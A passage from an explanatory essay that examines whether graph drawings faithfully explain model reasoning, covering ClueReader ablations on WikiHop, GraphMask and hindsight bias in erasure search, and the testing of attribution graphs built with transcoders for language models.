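| Candidate nodes | 65.87% | −5.58 | 44.77% | −3.48 |
| Mention nodes | 63.34% | −8.11 | 4.97% | −43.28 |
| Support nodes | 62.02% | −9.43 | 48.54% | +0.29 |
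| All message passing | 52.69% | −18.76 | 37.72% | −10.53 |

Without message passing, accuracy on WikiHop fell by almost 19 points, which is the best evidence that ClueReader works out some of its answers in the graph. But the two types of node at the start of the chain hardly mattered. The whole WikiHop development set has 5,129 questions, so the net losses were at most 26 questions without subject nodes and 35 without reasoning nodes. On MedHop, each loss was three questions out of 342. If ClueReader usually got from the memorial to the borough through the "Hampton Wick" nodes, isolating those nodes should have lowered accuracy much more.

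One possible explanation is redundancy. Support nodes have direct edges to the mentions and candidates in their documents, so they may supply much of the same information as the reasoning nodes. The gates also give every node the subject's name as part of the question. ClueReader might therefore use the chain when it is present without depending on it. Removing reasoning and support nodes together would test this, but *ClueReader* reports no joint removals. If the two kinds of node duplicate each other, the loss from removing both should be well above the sum of the separate losses, which is about 10 points.

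Gao and colleagues attribute this to the small number of subject and reasoning nodes in the graphs, but they give no counts. Their explanation is doubtful for reasoning nodes, because ClueReader takes these from every document that contains the subject or a candidate, and WikiHop's documents average about 100 tokens, long enough to contain quite a few names and noun phrases. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen mention nodes would show whether the number of nodes is the reason.

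The averages may also hide individual cases. If 50 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the table would show a net loss of only 30. The chain could be essential for a small group of questions. Something similar happened with Entity-GCN, the earlier graph-based reader. A removal test by its designers suggested that its coreference edges, which join different expressions for the same thing, were of marginal benefit. Schlichtkrull and colleagues later found that the model relied on some of them, mostly where text matching had failed. Only 2.3% of the coreference edges it relied on joined mentions that also matched as text, compared with 32.4% of all coreference edges.

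ClueReader's reasoning nodes could be similar. The six WikiHop questions in the drawings might even be among those that need these nodes, which would be easy to check by rerunning the six with the reasoning nodes isolated. But the averages don't support the general claim that ClueReader answers by following the chain.

The result for candidate nodes is puzzling. If $\gamma$ was 1, as the accuracy figures suggest, mention scores did not count towards the answer. The model would then have scored an isolated candidate node using little more than the candidate's name and the question, just as it would without any message passing. Yet accuracy was 65.87% with candidate nodes isolated and 52.69% without message passing. Perhaps the mention scores did count, or the isolation was incomplete. Retraining could also explain the difference, but Gao and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the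 model for any of these tests.

Isolating the mention nodes lowered ClueReader's accuracy on MedHop by 43.28 points, to 4.97%. Guessing at random among nine candidates would give more than twice that accuracy. Removing all message passing also stops every message to and from the mention nodes, yet it lowered accuracy only about a quarter as much. A loss of information alone should not push accuracy below chance, so the isolation probably disrupted ClueReader in some other way.

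### Graphs unlike any in training

If a researcher deletes edges from a graph and the model's answer changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or just that the graph no longer resembles those the model saw in training. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, separated the two with artificial graphs, each with either a "house" or a "grid" pattern attached to a random network. The model had to identify the pattern, so the informative edges were those in the pattern.

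When they removed the uninformative edges first, the model's accuracy fell, even though this should have been harmless. The drop disappeared after they fine-tuned the model, which means they briefly retrained it on graphs with the same kind of removal. When they removed the pattern's edges first, accuracy dropped sharply even after fine-tuning, as it should have.

Their procedure, GInX-Eval, uses this to test explanation methods. It removes the 10% of edges that a method ranks highest, fine-tunes the model on the reduced training graphs and measures its accuracy on reduced test graphs. It then repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall early. In their comparison, the edges that five well-known methods ranked highest were less informative than randomly chosen edges. One of the five was occlusion, which ranks parts of the input by removing them.

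Because GInX-Eval fine-tunes the model after removing edges, it measures what a model could learn from the remaining edges rather than what the original model used. Suppose two documents both place Hampton Wick in Richmond upon Thames and the original model used only the first. After fine-tuning without that document, the model could learn to use the second, and its accuracy would not fall. The first document would then be rated uninformative, although the original answer depended on it. Amara and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which accuracy may hold steady while correlated edges are removed one by one and then drop suddenly when the last of them is removed.

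Text has the same problem. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that researchers usually delete words or replace them with fixed values, and argues that altered inputs should stay within the model's training distribution. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both computed from inputs with parts missing, so this objection applies to them too.

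### A search that knows the answer

Removing edges one at a time can miss duplicates. Erasure search instead looks for the smallest set of edges that can be kept without changing the prediction, and treats that set as the explanation. This is impractical for large graphs, since even 30 edges have about a billion possible subsets. Schlichtkrull and colleagues identified a worse fault, which they call hindsight bias. The search starts from the answer and looks for any small set of edges that could produce it, whether or not the model used that set.

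They demonstrated this with a task whose correct explanation is known. Each graph has a central node connected to between 6 and 12 others by coloured edges. The question names two colours, and the model must say whether the first colour has more edges than the second. Suppose a graph has five black edges, three blue and two red, and the question is whether black outnumbers blue. The model has to count all eight black and blue edges and ignore the red ones.

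A single black edge is enough to produce the same answer, because one is more than zero. Erasure search will therefore keep one black edge and discard the other nine. If blue had outnumbered black, the search could have discarded every edge, since zero is not more than zero. Both explanations would pass a test of whether the remaining edges are enough for the prediction, but they would misrepresent a model that counts.

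### How GraphMask works

GraphMask, the method that Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed to avoid these faults, starts by running the trained reader as usual and recording every node's vector and every message in each layer. To avoid the instability that deleting messages can cause, it puts a substitute in the place of each message that it drops. For a message $m_{u,v}^{(k)}$ from node $u$ to node $v$ in layer $k$, the new message is

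$$\tilde{m}_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)}\, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

where $z$ is a gate, equal to 1 if the message stays and 0 if it goes. The substitute $b^{(k)}$ is a learned baseline, a vector that is the same for every dropped message in that layer. It keeps the number of incoming messages constant but can't carry anything specific to the question.

A small neural network $g$ then predicts the gate from the two nodes' vectors and the message:

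$$z_{u,v}^{(k)} = g\big(h_u^{(k-1)}, h_v^{(k-1)}, m_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)$$

This design protects against hindsight bias. The network uses only what was available to the reader when it computed each message, not later layers or the final answer. It also learns one rule from many training questions and applies it to new ones, so it can't choose a convenient set of edges for a single question. To keep one black edge, it would have to treat that edge differently from four others that look the same.

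Training adjusts the gate predictor and the baselines, while the reader's own parameters stay fixed. The aim is to keep as few messages as possible without changing the reader's output much:

$$\max_{\lambda}\,\min_{g,\,b}\; \sum_{G} \Big( N_{kept}(G) + \lambda\,\big(D(G) - \beta\big) \Big)$$

Here $N_{kept}(G)$ is the number of messages that survive in graph $G$, $D(G)$ is the difference between the reader's outputs before and after masking, and $\beta$ is the largest difference tolerated, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues set at 0.03. If the difference exceeds $\beta$, $\lambda$ grows and makes accuracy more important than sparsity. Otherwise, $\lambda$ shrinks and training drops more messages.

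The methods scored as follows on the colour-counting task. Precision is the share of kept edges that were relevant, recall is the share of relevant edges that the method kept, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
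| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained across graphs | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

GNNExplainer, which learns edge weights for one graph at a time, kept no irrelevant edges but missed about five-sixths of the relevant ones. GraphMask had nearly the same problem when Schlichtkrull and colleagues fitted it to each graph separately, so its advantage comes from learning across graphs. The task is simple, with a single layer of message passing, and integrated gradients, a method based on the output's sensitivity to each edge, also did well. Explanations of a real reader are harder to check because nobody knows the right one in advance.

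### What a WikiHop reader used

Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied GraphMask to a version of Entity-GCN that starts from GloVe word vectors, as ClueReader does. This version has three layers of message passing without attention, and its nodes are mentions of entities. Three types of edge join mentions that have matching text, occur in the same document, or refer to the same thing. A fourth type joins all remaining pairs, like the catch-all edge in the 2021 account of ClueReader.

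GraphMask kept 27% of the messages, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, from 59.0% to 58.6%. Dropping a random quarter of the kept messages lowered it further to 55.2%, so most of the reduction was not simply slack that any choice of edges would have exploited. This is how the kept messages were distributed:

| Type of edge | Share of all edges | Kept messages, first layer | Kept messages, second layer | Kept messages, third layer |
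|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text | 8.1% | 9.4% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Same document | 13.2% | 5.9% | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| Coreference | 4.2% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
| No other link | 73.5% | 31.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |

Almost a third of all kept messages travelled in the first layer between mentions with no textual link. About three-quarters of the paths began with such a step, then followed one or two edges connecting mentions that had matching text or appeared in the same document. A person following clues would have no reason to begin this way. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that the model may use the first layer to pool information from the whole context.

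The same experiment shows how misleading hindsight bias can be on real questions. GNNExplainer assigned 83.8% of its total importance to the last layer and 4.3% to the first. In most cases, it kept only edges that led directly into the predicted answer, which were enough to reproduce the prediction. But dropping all edges in the first layer lowered accuracy by 26 points, while dropping all those in the last layer lowered it by only 7.

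Disruption may account for some of the 26-point fall. Accuracy was 33.1% with the first layer's edges dropped but 45.2% when GraphMask kept no messages in any layer, probably because it replaced the missing messages with baselines. The size of the fall is therefore unreliable, though it would take a lot of disruption to reverse the order of the layers.

GraphMask kept at least one message to mentions of the predicted answer in 99.7% of cases. The kept edges connected the predicted answer to the subject of the query in 72.1% of cases, but the average candidate had such a connection in 69.2%. A drawing of this connection is therefore weak evidence that the model follows a path from the question to the answer.

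With 20 candidates, about 14 would have a path from the query. If each candidate started with a 5% chance of being the winner, finding a path to one of them would raise its chance to only about 5.2%. A viewer who takes the path from the memorial to Richmond upon Thames as the reason for the answer overlooks the similar paths to most of the other boroughs. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that message passing carries evidence to the alternatives as well as to the winner.

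The path to the winner could still have mattered if the messages along it favoured Richmond while those along another path counted against its rival. But the reason for the answer would then be what the messages contained, which neither the presence nor the thickness of an edge shows.

GraphMask can't show this either. It identifies messages that the reader can do without when baselines replace them, but it doesn't show what the remaining messages contribute. The messages it keeps also vary somewhat between training runs. Across five runs with different random seeds, agreement on which messages to keep was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

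### Checking a published drawing

These results suggest a series of checks for any figure that presents a graph as a model's reasoning. The early checks are easy to run, and the later ones depend on them.

1. State what the drawing shows. For each line, this means the layer, the head, the direction and any averaging or scaling; for each node, the score and the rule that turned it into a shade. Without these details, nobody can tell which weights to remove in a later test.

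2. Include wrong answers, chosen at random, and the paths to losing candidates. The figures of 72.1% and 69.2% show why the losing candidates matter even when the model is right.

3. Compare the marked edges with random ones and with those from other training runs. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested graph networks designed to produce their own explanations. On one set of molecules, the network ProtGNN had an unfaithfulness score of 0.00, which looks perfect, but random parts of the graph of the same size also scored 0.00. On another set, the explanations from a network called GISST averaged 0.22 and random ones 0.15, where lower is better. Retraining with other seeds, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for text classifiers, shows whether the thick lines stay in place.

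4. Remove the marked evidence from the trained model and record the score of every candidate. It is best to replace messages, as GraphMask does, and to compare the effect with that of replacing the messages on an equal number of unmarked edges. Edges that might duplicate each other should also go together. Rewiring the graph at random, as in the shuffled-graph experiments, tests whether the edges matter in general but not whether the marked ones do.

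5. Edit the source text and rebuild the graph. The edited document is still ordinary prose, so the model is less likely to fail simply because the input is strange. The edit should also produce a definite prediction about the new answer.

For the memorial question, a researcher could edit the first document to place the memorial in a different village, which another document places in a different borough on the list. The model should switch to that borough if it follows the chain, but keep its original answer if it ignores the first document. It could ignore the first document because the memorial's name contains the words "Hampton Wick". The model could match those words in the question to the second document and find Richmond upon Thames in a single step, while the drawing still showed all the edges of the longer chain. If the answer stayed the same after the edit, the chain would be a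 poor explanation of it.

The test also needs a control, such as an edit of similar size to a sentence off the path. One successful edit proves little about other questions, so the test needs edits on many questions.

### Attribution graphs for language models

Researchers now draw graphs of the computation inside large language models, which have no reasoning graph of their own. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for producing these "attribution graphs". Groups at Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and elsewhere have joined Anthropic in replicating and extending the method, according to Neuronpedia, an interpretability research website.

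The method starts with the model's feed-forward layers, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The researchers train a substitute, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of these layers using units called features. Training penalises feature activity, so only about a hundred features are active for any token, and many correspond to something a person can name. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

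For a given prompt, the nodes of the attribution graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible next tokens, and error nodes. An error node stands for the part of a layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target through all direct routes. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose one source has an activity of 2.0 and a connection of 0.6, and another has an activity of 5.0 and a connection of −0.1. Their edges are 1.2 and −0.5. If an error node adds 0.2, the target's input is 0.9.

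These edges avoid several problems with attention weights. They reflect the size of what the source sends and whether it raises or lowers the target's input. They also imply predictions, such as that halving the first source's activity should lower the target's input by 0.6 if nothing else changes.

That condition is demanding. The sums are exact only because the method freezes the model's attention weights at the values they had for this prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the direct effects therefore leave out any influence a feature has on the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graphs show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it.

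In their main example, the model is given the beginning of a made-up acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and continues with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output, but "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends. A viewer judging by the edges could wrongly conclude that "National" was irrelevant.

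The published picture is also much simpler than the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%, and leaves hundreds of nodes with tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then group similar features and label the groups by hand, so viewers depend on those labels as much as viewers of ClueReader's drawings depend on the node names.

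### How researchers test attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so the main worry is that the original works differently. One test is to run the substitute alone, without error nodes. For an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder produced the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, which made the test harder. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from its own study of memory in AI agents. The two figures come from different models and prompts, so they aren't comparable. Even 98.7% agreement wouldn't show that the substitute and the original work the same way, because the test compares only their outputs.

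For an individual graph, researchers put the error nodes back so that the substitute model reproduces the original exactly on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the match is exact because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder missed. The match is therefore not evidence that the explanation is right.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output entirely through features. The completeness score also gives partial credit to features whose inputs come mostly from other features or the prompt. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open software library for this method, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

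High completeness can hide a serious failure. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers changed a single fact stored in a language model, then drew attribution graphs with the transcoder from before the change. On prompts about the changed fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score moved much on prompts about related facts that had not changed. The error nodes accounted for what the transcoder could no longer represent, so anyone who checked only completeness could have missed that the graph failed on the changed fact. Further training of the transcoder on general text did not fix the problem.

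*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction from replacement. Reconstruction is how closely the transcoder's output matches that of the layers it stands in for. The paper treats the replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of reconstruction. Replacement is how well the whole substitute model behaves like the original when it runs by itself. The paper argues that replacement matters more, because a substitute that explains the original's behaviour should produce it unaided and respond to disturbances in the same way.

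Ameisen and colleagues test the response to disturbances directly by changing the activity along a feature's direction in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They call this agreement mechanistic faithfulness. The changes were generally in the direction the graphs predicted, with some deviations. This is much stronger evidence than an exact match achieved with error nodes, because the graph could have failed the test. The objection about unfamiliar inputs still applies, since the altered activity may be one that the model never produces by itself.

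The name "attribution graph" also covers a different method for models that write out their reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests this method by altering parts of the input in order of their supposed importance. The method beat a simpler way of using the same attribution scores in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, one of them multi-hop, with an average improvement of 11%. This shows that the graphs rank parts of the input better than the simpler method does, but the test doesn't check whether the intermediate steps in the graphs are right.

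### Attribution graphs on multi-hop questions

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used circuit tracing on the kind of question ClueReader was built for. They ran Llama-3 8B on questions from HotpotQA and two similar collections, with retrieved passages, and added up the features' contributions by token to get a graph of influences between tokens. For each collection, they compared 500 graphs from answers that another language model judged correct with 500 from answers it judged wrong.

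The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and their influence was less concentrated in a single node. Unlike ClueReader's drawings, this comparison includes wrong answers. A classifier trained on the graphs was also, on average, 11.53% more accurate at identifying wrong answers than the model was when asked to judge itself. But these differences between groups don't explain why the model chose a particular answer. Some of them could also have other causes, since a graph with more tokens can have longer paths whatever the quality of the reasoning.

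In a set of 667 questions with both helpful and distracting passages, Guo and colleagues found that the graphs of wrong answers showed less influence among the question's tokens in the early layers. So in those layers, they multiplied the attention between question tokens by 1.5 and halved the attention to retrieved passages. In later layers, they multiplied the attention linking the question to the text the model was generating by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers.

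They take the gain as a sign that these errors are closely tied to how the model distributes its attention. The experiment shows that changing attention can improve answers. It gives weaker support for the graphs, because they treat attention patterns as fixed and so can't explain how those patterns arise. The only comparison is with the unmodified model, and a general shift of attention towards the question might help with distracting passages regardless of what the graphs showed. Applying the same multipliers in other layers would better test whether the graphs had identified the right place to intervene.
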